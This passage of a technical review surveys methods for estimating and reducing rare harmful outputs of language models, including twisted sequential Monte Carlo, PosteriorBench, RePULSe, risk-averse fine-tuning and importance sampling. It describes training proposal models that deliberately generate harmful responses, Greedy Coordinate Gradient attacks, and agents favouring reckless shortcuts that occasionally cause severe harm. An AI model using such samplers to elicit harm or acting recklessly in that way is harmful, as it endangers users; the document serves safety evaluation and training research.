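The underweighted share at a step is the probability, under the target, of a partial response that the twist gives at most 1/M of its proper probability. Adding particles shrinks only the first term. A larger M can shrink the second, but N must then rise in proportion to M.

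In the earlier harmful set, half of the probability belongs to dangerous instructions written as computer code. If a twist trained on plain English gives the code a ten-thousandth of its proper probability, the second term is at least 0.5 for every M up to 10,000. Using a larger M raises the number of particles needed for an error of 0.1 from 2 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹². If the twist gives the code exactly zero probability, no number of particles will produce it.

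The same theorem is less worrying for suppression. Under the harmless target, the underweighted responses are harmless ones that the twist wrongly scores as dangerous, such as a frank answer about drug doses. Underweighting them makes the service worse but not less safe.

### A cost that grows with the logarithm

A second result removes the amplification described above. The responses would be exact if each run were weighted by its estimate, so Golowich and colleagues add an outer loop. After each run, the sampler returns a response with probability equal to the estimate divided by a constant K, capped at 1, and otherwise starts again. In the example with one overrated token, a run taken over by the bad beginning has an estimate of about 1/32, compared with about 1 for a normal run. The loop therefore returns its response 1/32 as often as a normal run's, which cancels the 32-fold amplification.

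If the twist is within a factor C_∞ of the perfect one at every partial response, the error is at most δ with a number of particles on the order of

T × C_∞⁴ × C_act² × log(C_∞ × T / δ)

and on the order of C_∞² × log(1/δ) restarts. For 1,000 tokens and C_∞ = 2, going from an error of 0.1 to one in a million slightly more than doubles the particle count and multiplies the limit on restarts by six. Under the general bound, the same change costs a factor of ten billion.

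The proof also shows that the loop delivers any set of responses with at most 1 + δ times its target probability, which is even more useful for rare events. If the responses that the judge misses have a target probability of 5 in a million, a δ of 0.1 keeps their probability to at most 5.5 in a million. A total variation bound of 0.1 would allow it to reach about 10 percent.

### Whether anyone can check the condition

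For the harmless target, an operator can largely avoid the condition on the twist. Because the estimate is unbiased, the probability that the loop delivers a response from any given set of passing responses is at most the set's base-model probability divided by K × d, where d is the share of runs that end in a delivery. This holds for any twist that never gives zero to a beginning that could still pass. With K = 2 and half of the runs delivering, no response becomes more common than under the base model. If a bad twist makes the estimates erratic and d falls to 0.1, still with K = 2, a response can become at most five times as common. A few hundred runs are enough to measure d, because delivery is not a rare event. The loop can still deliver harmful responses that the judge misses, and when harm is rare, plain rejection achieves the same result with a fraction of the computation.

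No such workaround exists for the harmful target. The perfect twist of the empty response equals p, so a twist that is accurate within a factor of two everywhere already provides an estimate of p within a factor of two. For longer beginnings, the twist must distinguish one that leads to harm in one of a million continuations from one that does so in one of ten million. Checking a single such value by brute force takes millions of continuations. The twist must also be this accurate for every beginning, including the ones that matter most, which the base model hardly ever produces.

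Golowich and colleagues had trouble measuring even the weaker, average conditions in the prompt-switching experiments, although they could sample the target freely and the texts were at most 64 tokens long. The ratios needed for the chi-square divergence varied too much to estimate, so they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. They called the worst-case action-level coverage "essentially impossible to compute".

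Comparing estimates of p from repeated runs of the sampler also does not show whether they are accurate. If every run misses the code instructions, the estimates can agree closely at half the true value.

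## Twisted proposals and the shortage of harmful examples to learn from

The particle bounds all depend on how accurately the twist predicts the outcome of a partial response. Nobody can write such a function by hand, so developers train one on sampled responses. The twist can learn about harm only from harmful responses, which the base model hardly ever produces.

### The optimal twist and its proposal

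For a potential φ that scores whole responses, Zhao and colleagues show that the optimal twist of a partial response is the expected final potential:

ψ*(x₁, …, x_t) = Σ P(continuation | x₁, …, x_t) × φ(whole response)

The sum runs over every possible continuation. With a yes-or-no potential, it equals v for the harmful target and 1 − v for the harmless one. Only the ratios between the twist's values for partial responses of the same length matter, so a twist that is ten times too high everywhere works as well as the exact one.

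The optimal twist also satisfies a recursion, in which a is the next token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

ψ*(x₁, …, x_t) = Σ P(a | x₁, …, x_t) × ψ*(x₁, …, x_t, a)

In practice, there are too many possible responses to start from the judge's verdicts on finished ones and work backwards to the first token. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2 Small, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

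Reweighting each next-token probability by the twist gives what Zhao and colleagues call the twist-induced proposal:

q(a | x₁, …, x_t) = P(a | x₁, …, x_t) × ψ(x₁, …, x_t, a) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over all next tokens. The particle's weight for the step is Z / ψ(x₁, …, x_t), whichever token it draws, and no other proposal gives less variable weights at a single step. With the optimal twist, the recursion makes every weight exactly 1. To limit computation, a network outputs twist values for the whole vocabulary at once. At the last token, the judge would have to score tens of thousands of possible endings, so the proposal uses a learned estimate instead, and the weight includes the judge's score for the one ending drawn.

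Suppose responses have two tokens, first A or B and then X or Y, and a response is harmful if it ends in Y. The base model produces A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. It then produces Y with probability 0.0001 after A and 0.1 after B, and these are the optimal twist values for the harmful target at A and B. For the empty response, the optimal twist is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001099, which is p, the base model's overall probability of a harmful response.

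| First token | Base model | Chance of harm afterwards | Proposal for the harmful target | Proposal for the harmless target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.01% | 9% | 99.1% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 91% | 0.9% |

The harmful proposal makes B 91 times as likely and then always picks Y. The harmless proposal barely changes the first token's probabilities, even though one in ten responses that start with B is harmful. Its main change is at the second token, where it always picks X.

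If a learned twist assigns B a value of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the harmful proposal picks A and B about equally often. Each BY response then has about ten times the weight of an AY response, so the average weight is still 0.001099. If the twist for B were zero, the proposal would never sample B, and the estimate would miss 91 percent of the harm.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train the twist with contrastive twist learning, which raises the twist on partial responses from the target distribution and lowers it on partial responses from the distribution that the current twist implies. This second distribution is the base model's probability multiplied by the twist. Once the twist is optimal, the two distributions coincide and the updates cancel.

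In the two-token example, a learner might start with a twist of 1 everywhere. B comes first 91 percent of the time under the target, but only 1 percent of the time under the untrained twist. The first updates therefore raise B's twist with a net strength of 0.90 and lower A's by the same amount. The updates stop when B's twist is 1,000 times A's, the ratio of 0.1 to 0.0001.

But the learner cannot draw from the target, because the twist is being trained to make that possible. In the usual workaround, which Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe in *PosteriorBench*, the learner draws a batch from the model as currently twisted and uses importance weights to make the batch stand in for both groups. Every draw helps to lower the twist, but only hits, the draws that fall in the target set, contribute meaningfully to raising it. A batch with no hits gives the learner no information about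 the behaviour.

With an untrained twist and batches of 500, more than half of the batches contain no hit even at p = 0.0011. At p = 10⁻⁶, only one batch in 2,000 contains a hit. When a batch has a single hit, that hit receives nearly all the raising weight, so the update raises the twist on each of its prefixes, including phrases unrelated to the harm. Identifying which words mattered requires several different hits.

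An ordinary classifier can also supply a twist. *Foresight* (2026) trains one to distinguish states on the way to a rare event from typical states. For text, the classifier would be trained on equal numbers of beginnings from harmful and ordinary responses. The harmful target produces a given beginning v/p times as often as the base model does, so the ideal classifier's odds are v/p, which is the optimal twist up to a constant. However, *Foresight* requires a way to sample the rare set directly. It starts simulated paths inside the set, lets them run, and reverses them. Language models lack a comparable supply of harmful responses in the base model's own proportions.

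### A harmless twist has almost nothing to learn from

For suppression, the optimal twist is 1 − v. The recursion implies that, at every length, the average of v over the base model's partial responses is p. If p is one in a million, at most two partial responses in a million can have a v of one half or more, and the optimal twist is almost exactly 1 for nearly all the others.

A network that outputs 1 for everything therefore has an average error of one in a million, but it is useless because the proposal it induces is the base model itself. Suppose another network recognises, late in the response, 95 percent of the beginnings that lead to harm. Steering with it would cut the risk by a factor of 20. Yet a validation set of 100,000 ordinary responses would probably contain no harmful ones, so both networks would get a perfect score.

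Training also depends on harmful responses appearing in the batch. If the learner starts from a twist of 1 and a batch contains no harmful response, the weights that raise and lower the twist are equal for every response, so the update is exactly zero. If one response in a batch of 500 is harmful, its prefixes receive a net weight of −1/500. When learning a twist that favors harmful responses, the same response would receive a net weight of 499/500. A higher learning rate can make up for the smaller weight, but it cannot make harmful responses appear in more batches.

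An imperfect harmless twist also disturbs ordinary text. If its values are off by a random 1 percent from token to token, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered model and the base model can reach about 0.05 over 1,000 tokens, some 50,000 times what perfect suppression requires. Most of this would be harmless variation in wording, but it does not make the model safer. An operator could avoid it by using the twist only where the predicted chance of harm exceeds, say, 10 percent. That would help most where a final check comes too late, as with streamed text. But it requires a good estimate of v on the beginnings that ordinary training data lack, so the operator must still find harmful examples.

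### The first hits

Yang and colleagues point out that learning the harmful twist from data is itself a rare-event problem, because harmful outputs are so scarce. If they occur with probability p = 10⁻⁶, collecting a hundred examples takes about a hundred million draws.

Once a twist has learned something, drawing from the twisted model produces further hits in far fewer draws, but it also narrows the search. In the earlier example, where the harmful set contains instructions in plain English and in code, the first hits might all be in English. If the twisted model then produces English instructions in 90 percent of its draws and behaves like the base model in the rest, code instructions appear once in 20 million draws, compared with once in two million from the base model.

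Liu and colleagues compared twisted SMC with their weighted-ensemble method. For toxic stories from a small model, where p was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, they ran twisted SMC 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. On average, 45 percent of the samples were toxic, and the average estimate of p was within about 11 percent of the reference value. But 12.5 percent of the runs gave an estimate of zero, and the reported spread between runs was three times the average estimate, so an operator would have learned little from a single run.

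On Llama-3.1-8B, the twist made the sampler worse at finding harmful responses. For prompts about hate and harassment, the base model gave a harmful response 3.8 percent of the time and the twisted sampler 1.2 percent. For prompts about illegal goods, the base model's rate was 0.25 percent, so five runs of 1,024 plain draws would have produced about 13 harmful responses, but five runs of twisted SMC produced none. The budget was small, and the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who may not have tuned the twist as its inventors would. The result still shows that a badly trained twist can steer sampling away from the harm it is supposed to find.

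### Climbing through less rare events

Reliability engineers often reach a rare event through a series of commoner ones. If a score measures how close a response is to the harmful set, and harm means a score of at least τ, the small probability splits into larger factors:

P(score ≥ τ) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ τ | score ≥ L_K)

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the adaptive version of this idea, which picks each threshold from the scores of the current samples. This version discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest, and randomly alters the copies so that they differ again.

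In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, four of the five researchers on the weighted-ensemble study, applied the idea to twists in Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC. Xun and colleagues describe the method as using a classifier's score as a curriculum, applying contrastive twist learning to samples with progressively higher scores. The twist can then learn from responses that are only slightly worse than usual before its training samples include any harmful ones.

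If p = 10⁻⁶ and one sample in ten passes each of six levels, 1,000 draws per level give about 100 successes at every level, including the last. That is 6,000 draws in total, whereas direct sampling would need about a hundred million to get the same number of successes. The calculation is idealised because it assumes that the sampler at each level reproduces all the responses above the previous threshold in the right proportions. If an early twist favours rude stories over calm ones, the later levels may never include a calmly worded set of dangerous instructions.

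The method also requires a graded score. Angell and colleagues use a five-step judge with harm starting at 0.75, which leaves only two intermediate thresholds, 0.25 and 0.5. A one-in-a-million probability is then the product of three factors. At best, each factor is one in a hundred, and getting 100 successes at every level takes about 30,000 draws in total. With a yes-or-no judge, there are no intermediate levels, so the method saves no draws.

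Researchers disagree about how often rare catastrophes come with a useful score. Xun and colleagues think that most unwanted behaviours are binary, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does not, and that an intermediate signal needs careful design for each behaviour. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data. They point out that a useful score must also rank incomplete attempts and attempts that never cause the event. A classifier can output a probability even for a binary event, but that probability may track how alarming the text looks rather than how close it is to catastrophe. Liu and colleagues observe that a harm score mainly measures harm already visible in the text, so openings with very different chances of leading to harm get similarly uninformative scores.

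### PosteriorBench

Researchers had tested twist learning and competing methods mostly in their own settings, often with graded scores. In November 2026 Xun and colleagues, three of them at the research lab Transluce, published PosteriorBench, a common test that uses only yes-or-no labels. It measures how efficiently a method can build a sampler that draws responses showing a given behaviour in the same proportions as the base model produces them. When the behaviour is harmful, this distribution is the harmful target.

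To have known answers to compare against, the researchers drew a billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million to each of 20 user prompts. They labelled the responses for seven behaviours detectable by simple text search, such as profanity, mentions of goblins, Chinese characters and repeated words. From the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, they chose 21 as tasks, in which the probability of the behaviour ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The responses that showed a task's behaviour are exact samples from its target distribution, and the researchers held back 250 of them per task for scoring.

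A sampler must show the behaviour in at least 10 percent of its responses and use no more than two model inferences per response. Generating a response, scoring it, or taking a gradient step on it each counts as one inference. The benchmark compares the sampler's hits, meaning responses that show the behaviour, with the true hits using two Kullback–Leibler divergences. The divergence of the true hits from the sampler's hits measures coverage, and is large if the sampler rarely produces common forms of the behaviour. The divergence in the other direction measures realism, and is large if the sampler produces hits that the base model would rarely generate. Each response's contribution to the coverage average is capped at 50. A sampler that misses the 10 percent threshold is scored as if it always gave the same canned response, which includes a coverage divergence of almost 50.

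The baseline is supervised fine-tuning, which samples outputs from the base model, keeps the hits, and trains a copy of the model on them. The table shows averages over three runs on each task after about 500,000 inferences.

| Method | How it learns | Failed runs out of 63 | Coverage divergence | Realism divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on true hits from the base model | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
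| GFlowNet fine-tuning | Makes each hit's probability proportional to its base-model probability | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| Contrastive twist learning | Leaves the model frozen and trains a small network to adjust its token probabilities | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| GDC | Trains on reweighted samples from an earlier version of itself | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 |
| KL-DPG | Trains on its own reweighted samples | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 |

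None of the earlier training methods was more efficient than this baseline at any budget, except that GFlowNet did better on realism at its largest budget, by less than a standard error. Twist learning had a higher median hit rate than fine-tuning, 44 percent against 24, but its hits were less representative. Zhao and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on exact target samples worked at least as well as twist learning. They judged it less efficient, but according to Xun and colleagues, they had compared it only with twist learning that received a graded signal.

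The earlier methods failed because they had too few hits to learn from. All their failed runs at this budget were on tasks where the behaviour had a probability below 1 percent, and for most it was below one in 10,000. Apart from KL-DPG's, few of these runs succeeded even when the required hit rate was lowered to 1 percent, because most of those that still failed never produced the behaviour in 1,024 draws.

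Fine-tuning also takes a lot of compute. It uses about a million inferences, three quarters of them to draw responses. With that budget, the median training set contained 304 hits, but the expected number on the rarest task would be about eight. The fine-tuned model did learn more than the hits themselves, since a sampler that only replayed them did worse on both measures on every task.

Methods that need no training take much less compute to start. An operator can have another model write candidate system prompts and pick the best, or steer the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. Prompting and steering improved little after about 100,000 inferences. Fine-tuning matched them at around a million and kept improving.

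The remaining gap is large on one profanity task, where the base model swears about once in 18,000 responses when asked what "get sandbagged" means. Fine-tuning reached a coverage divergence of 3.1 after 3.7 million inferences, and the best selected prompt reached 25.1 after only 19,000. The steered model hit the cap of 50 and produced mostly broken words.

Xun and colleagues use a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis to estimate how many draws are needed to get an accurate estimate of p by reweighting the samples. The number is about e raised to the coverage divergence, then divided by the hit rate. That is at most about 220 for the fine-tuned sampler but at least 80 billion for the prompted one, which is millions of times more than plain sampling needs to see a hit. The prompt makes swearing common, but the model then swears in ways it otherwise hardly ever would.

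Hit rate is therefore a poor guide for choosing a proposal. Picking prompts by hit rate alone gave worse values for both divergences than also accounting for how probable the hits were under the base model. Drawing from a mixture of up to 16 prompts improved coverage without making realism worse. Blending a sampler's token probabilities with the base model's lowered both divergences for every method tested, which suggests that the samplers favour the behaviour too strongly. Steering's success depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity, as it always passed the threshold for profanity and always failed for goblins.

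The test is deliberately easy in some respects, with a small model, responses capped at 50 tokens, and a text search that identifies hits without error. But it also puts twisted methods at a disadvantage. Its yes-or-no labels rule out Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC. A submitted sampler must also report the exact probability of any response, so the twisted model ran alone, without the particles that normally correct a twist's errors. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well twisted SMC works with a good graded score.

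Larger models and longer responses did not make the problem easier. The researchers tested only prompting and steering on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and the divergences stayed high. They also tested the small model, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, on two behaviours that need a language model as judge: directly encouraging suicide and falsely claiming to have a body. These behaviours were not especially rare, at 2.2 and 8.6 in 10,000, but every method did worse on them than on the main tasks, partly because divergence accumulates over tokens. Even explicitly instructing the model to encourage suicide did not reach the 10 percent threshold in any run.

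## Training a model on the harmful outputs a sampler finds

Even an imperfect sampler of harmful responses can help with training, because developers can lower the model's probability of each response the sampler finds. Ordinary safety training samples its examples from the model itself, so harmful examples become scarcer as the training succeeds.

### Why reinforcement learning stalls in the tail

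In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates a response, a reward model scores it, and an update raises or lowers its probability. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, moves the parameters in the direction given by the average, over sampled responses, of

(r(x) − b) × ∇ log P(x)

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ log P(x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of x fastest. Training directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when it samples that response. Other updates can lower that probability indirectly, by making other responses more likely or similar ones less likely.

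Even exact gradients, which need no sampling, would suppress a harmful output more slowly as it became rarer. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and show that a response's contribution to the update is proportional to its probability. Suppose there are only two responses, a harmful one with reward 0 and a harmless one with reward 1. Under their equation, the harmful response's probability p falls at a rate of about 2p², so 1/p grows by 2 per unit of training time. Reducing p from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ takes 450 units, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before. Real networks may do better, since an update to one response also affects similar ones.

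Shang and colleagues call wrong rewards for improbable responses benign because they hardly change what the model learns. This is reassuring for average quality, but a correctly low reward for an improbable catastrophic response also hardly changes what the model learns, so it does little to suppress that response.

### How RePULSe works

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) tackle this problem in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Three of the four also worked on the twisted sequential Monte Carlo paper. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find bad responses while the first learns to avoid them. For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

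1. Define a target distribution proportional to P(x) × e^(−β × r(x)), where P is the model in its current state. A larger β favours low-reward responses more strongly.
2. Draw a few responses from the second model, the proposal, and update it towards the target by contrastive twist learning.
3. Give each of these responses its importance weight, P(x) × e^(−β × r(x)) / q(x), where q is the proposal, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
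4. Draw a separate set of responses from the first model. Update that model with ordinary RL on this set, and at the same time lower the log-probability of the weighted responses from step 3. A constant λ sets the strength of this second part.

The target changes with the current model, so the search moves on to whichever bad responses are still likely. Zhao and colleagues chose a training objective that penalises the proposal for missing parts of the target, because training doesn't directly lower the probability of a kind of harm that the proposal never produces. The sampler in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) is also designed for variety, and collects a small set of different failures for each prompt to use in further training.

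In theory, the second part of the update avoids the stall. Averaged over the harmful target, ∇ log P(x) is exactly the gradient of log p, whereas an ordinary penalty for harm follows the gradient of p. In the two-response example with λ = 0.1, the second part alone cuts p tenfold in about 11.5 units of training time, however small p already is. With the exponential target, the same argument applies to the logarithm of the model's average e^(−βr).

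This advantage depends on having samples from the target. Each prompt gets only four or five proposal draws in the main experiments, and β worked best between about 5 and 30. At β = 5, a response scoring one point lower than another gets 148 times the weight, unless the proposal's probabilities offset the difference. The push therefore often falls almost entirely on the group's worst response. If the proposal has found nothing harmful, that response may be harmless but clumsy.

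An earlier version also used REINFORCE for the second part, with the average reward of the bad samples as the baseline. It failed because it raised the probability of bad samples whose reward was above that average. The final version lowers the probability of all bad samples.

### A test where harm can be computed exactly

The first experiment used DistilGPT2, the single prompt "This man is a" and responses of at most two tokens. A response counted as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. Because the responses were so short, the researchers could add up the probability of every bad response by running the model about 50,000 times, once for each possible first token.

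Standard RL methods quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower value, with nearly the same average reward. This is the clearest evidence that standard methods stall and that a learned proposal can overcome the stall, because the measurement of harm has no sampling error.

However, the average reward came from a toxicity classifier and did not measure whether the text made sense. By the end of training, typical outputs were "member member" and "contributor contributor". When the researchers added a strong penalty for departing from the original model, the outputs became varied and sensible again. RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards, at a similar average return.

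### Larger models and equal budgets

Two further experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. The table gives their set-ups and the smallest non-zero rate of harm that evaluating one trained model could measure.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
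| Counted as harmful | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |
| Test prompts × samples | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Smallest non-zero rate | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with REINFORCE, with PPO (another standard RL algorithm), with REINFORCE plus an extra penalty on low rewards, and with a version of RePULSe that used the model itself as the proposal. RePULSe draws two sets of responses at each step, so they equalised the total number of samples by giving it two passes over the prompts and the other methods four. As a result, RePULSe made half as many updates to the model.

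The RePULSe paper plots the rate of harmful outputs against the average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. For SmolLM, RePULSe gave a better trade-off where the harm rate was low. For Llama, it improved the trade-off more generally. The advantage grew when every method got the same number of updates.

With such a penalty, the model with the highest possible return still produces some harm, so reducing harm further means accepting a lower return. At the coefficient of 2 used for Llama, that model lowers the odds of a response relative to one scoring 12 points higher by a factor of only e⁶, about 400.

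The researchers also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated method that optimises extra tokens at the end of a prompt. They attacked ten prompts per model, drew 1,000 responses to each, and counted an attack as successful if any response fell below the harm threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate in both experiments, though for Llama it did so mainly when λ was high.

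With ten prompts, a model's success rate can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. The measure is also insensitive to large improvements. A model that gives a harmful response in 1 percent of draws on an attacked prompt fails the test almost every time, as does a model that gives one in half of draws. A model that gives one in every 1,000 draws, on average, still fails 63 percent of the time.

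### How far the result reaches

Zhao and colleagues motivate their work with one-in-a-million failures, but their evaluations were too small to measure failures that rare. If one response in a million is harmful, even the larger test, with 50,000 responses, has only about a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one. If that test found no harmful responses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6 in 100,000. Pooling the training runs gives a better estimate of a method's average harm rate, but it does not guarantee that any one model's rate is low.

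The harm rates in these experiments were probably much higher than one in a million. In a supplementary analysis, the researchers averaged the returns of the worst 0.01 percent of SmolLM's responses and the worst 0.3 percent of Llama's. They chose these shares to give rewards similar to those below the harm thresholds, which suggests harm rates of very roughly one in 10,000 for SmolLM and three in 1,000 for Llama.

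A more serious weakness is that the reward model used in training also defined harm in the test. If the reward model scores a harmful response too highly, RePULSe does not train the language model to avoid it, and the test does not count it as a failure. If the reward model misses 20 percent of harmful responses and training eliminates all the others, the true rate falls only fivefold, while the measured rate falls to zero. The researchers did read samples to choose the thresholds, but they set them low so that most flagged responses would be egregiously bad, which meant missing some harmful ones.

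Low-reward outputs are not always dangerous, either. On ordinary prompts, the proposal tended to produce nonsense. For instance, the Llama proposal listed metals when asked about the health benefits of water. Some of the training therefore went into suppressing bad writing. The 20-token limit also made some responses hard to judge. The trained SmolLM often answered harmful requests with a compliment and a disclaimer about having no personal experiences, and the response was cut off before it was clear whether the model would help.

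The budget comparison favoured RePULSe because the strong penalties kept the models close to their starting points, so the baselines gained little from their extra updates. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat baselines trained for two passes but fell far short of those trained for four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to beat the baselines given much more computation, but only the two-token experiment supports this.

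The researchers also expect the proposal to have more trouble when the original model already rarely misbehaves, because the proposal then gets little signal to learn from. In the SmolLM experiment, the proposal drew about 200,000 responses. If the probability of a harmful response were 10⁻⁶, an untrained proposal would produce an average of 0.2 harmful responses in that many draws. It would have to learn to reach them by moving through merely poor responses with lower and lower reward. In limited tests, a target that kept only responses below a fixed threshold did worse, and the researchers suspect this is because it gives no signal when no sample qualifies. RePULSe therefore depends on a graded score, as do the methods that reach harmful outputs through a series of less rare events.

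If the search succeeds, the developer also has a proposal model trained to be harmful. Zhao and colleagues warn that someone could steal or misuse such a model if it is capable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) also cautions that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous, even during an evaluation. Its method instead trains models so that developers can forecast rare failures from risk scores on common inputs.

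### Optimising the worst outcomes

Risk-averse reinforcement learning changes the objective without training a proposal. It usually maximizes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, the objective includes only the worst tenth of outcomes.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Their algorithm generates a batch of responses and ranks them by return. It first trains on the full batch, then gradually narrows the selection to the lowest-ranked share α, so that the model sees good responses before it concentrates on bad ones. With a yes-or-no reward, this gradual start is essential whenever the share of harmful responses exceeds α, because otherwise every selected response would be equally bad and the model would have no better ones to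 learn from.

On the most negative movie-review prompts, GPT-2 trained this way had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 under ordinary RL. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored −1.11 with this method and −1.51 with ordinary RL, from a single training run. Both models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. The "tail" here is a set of difficult prompts, so the results show better average behaviour on hard inputs. They do not measure how often an ordinary prompt leads to a terrible response.

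CVaR speeds up training by a constant factor but does not remove the stall. In the two-response example, once p is below α, the objective is 1 − p/α, so its gradient is 1/α times the ordinary one. Training on the worst tenth of responses (α = 0.1) is therefore ten times faster, but each further tenfold reduction in p still takes ten times as long as the last. A one-in-a-million response makes up only one in 100,000 of the worst tenth. Setting α near 10⁻⁶ would concentrate training on that response, but the algorithm would have to generate about a million responses for each one it trained on.

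Researchers have since tested risk-averse training on larger models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model that accepts α as a setting, so an operator can choose how cautious it is at the time of use. The team, which also developed Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, tested models from 70 million parameters up to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adjustable model performed about as well as models trained separately for each α.

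Liu and colleagues tested tail training with the smallest model on a harm benchmark where higher scores are safer. A model trained on the worst tenth of responses averaged 8.48 over the worst fifth of its own responses, against 5.57 for one trained on the worst 90 percent. It also scored higher over the worst four fifths, so there was no visible loss of safety on more typical responses. They also had a separate language model judge the adjustable version of this model, a check the RePULSe experiments lacked. The judge never preferred the untrained model on the harm benchmark. But the smallest α in training was 0.1, and all the samples came from the model being trained.

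Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents in *TAP* (Tail-Aware Post-training). They argue that training on the average reward favours reckless shortcuts, because these usually succeed and only occasionally cause severe harm. TAP instead maximises an objective of the general form −(1/β) × log of the average e^(−βr), where r is the reward. Its gradient is, up to a constant, the second part of RePULSe's update, but TAP estimates it by reweighting the agent's own attempts. Across three open models and two benchmarks, the standard algorithm GRPO left every agent less safe than before training, while TAP made every agent safer. Accounting for the tail therefore matters even when harms are frequent enough for ordinary sampling to find. However, TAP cannot reweight catastrophic actions that the agent never attempts during training.

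*Beyond Average Safety*, by Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), addresses how later fine-tuning can make a safe model less safe. Their method limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount, and it outperformed existing methods on three tasks and three models. The limit covers only a fixed set of examples, so it cannot protect against kinds of harm missing from that set.

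## Estimating the probability of a rare harmful output

To learn whether such training has made harm rarer, developers must estimate p before and after it. The simplest estimate is the share of hits, meaning harmful responses, among n draws from the base model. Its relative error is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (n × p)) ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

Because n × p is the expected number of hits, the relative error depends almost entirely on how many hits the sample contains. Four hits leave an error of about 50 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent requires 100 hits, which takes 10⁸ draws at p = 10⁻⁶. At p = 10⁻⁹, Yang and colleagues estimate that about 10¹¹ draws are needed, equal to 40 days of ChatGPT traffic at the rate OpenAI reported in 2025.

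Plain sampling reveals moderately rare harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

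These runs used about three million responses per model but measured most of the individual probabilities only roughly. At 95 percent confidence, ten hits in 10,000 draws are compatible with a p from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000, and a single hit is compatible with a p from 2.5 to 560 in a million.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling produces more hits by drawing from a proposal and then averaging the weights of the harmful responses. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error of this estimate into two parts:

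(relative error)² = (1/n) × ((1 − h) / h + D / h)

Here h is the proposal's hit rate, and D is the chi-square divergence of the harmful target from the distribution of the proposal's hits. The first part comes from having too few hits and the second from uneven weights. The second part disappears if the proposal produces every kind of harmful response in the same proportions as the base model. With h = 0.5 and D = 10, 500 draws give an error of about 20 percent. At p = 10⁻⁴, plain sampling would need about 240,000 draws for the same precision.

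Angell and colleagues build their proposal by shifting the internal activations of the model under test so that unsafe responses become more common. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities at each token and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. Switching stops the weights from growing with length, because every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. Blending is a weaker safeguard because it only limits the ratio for each token. If the original model makes up a tenth of the blend, no token's ratio can exceed 10, but the ratios for 20 tokens could still multiply to 10²⁰.

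A search over a tenth of the requests sets the strength of the shift, the blend and the handover point, and the same proposal is then used for all requests. On the harmful requests, the estimates generally agreed with reference runs of 10,000 plain draws and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 10⁻⁴.

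The reference runs are too small to confirm that figure for any one request. At p = 10⁻⁴, a run of 10,000 draws contains one hit on average and none 37 percent of the time. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference run had no hits. A request with p = 10⁻⁵ therefore has about a 10 percent chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The agreement is good evidence for probabilities around one in 1,000 and above, but much weaker evidence below that.

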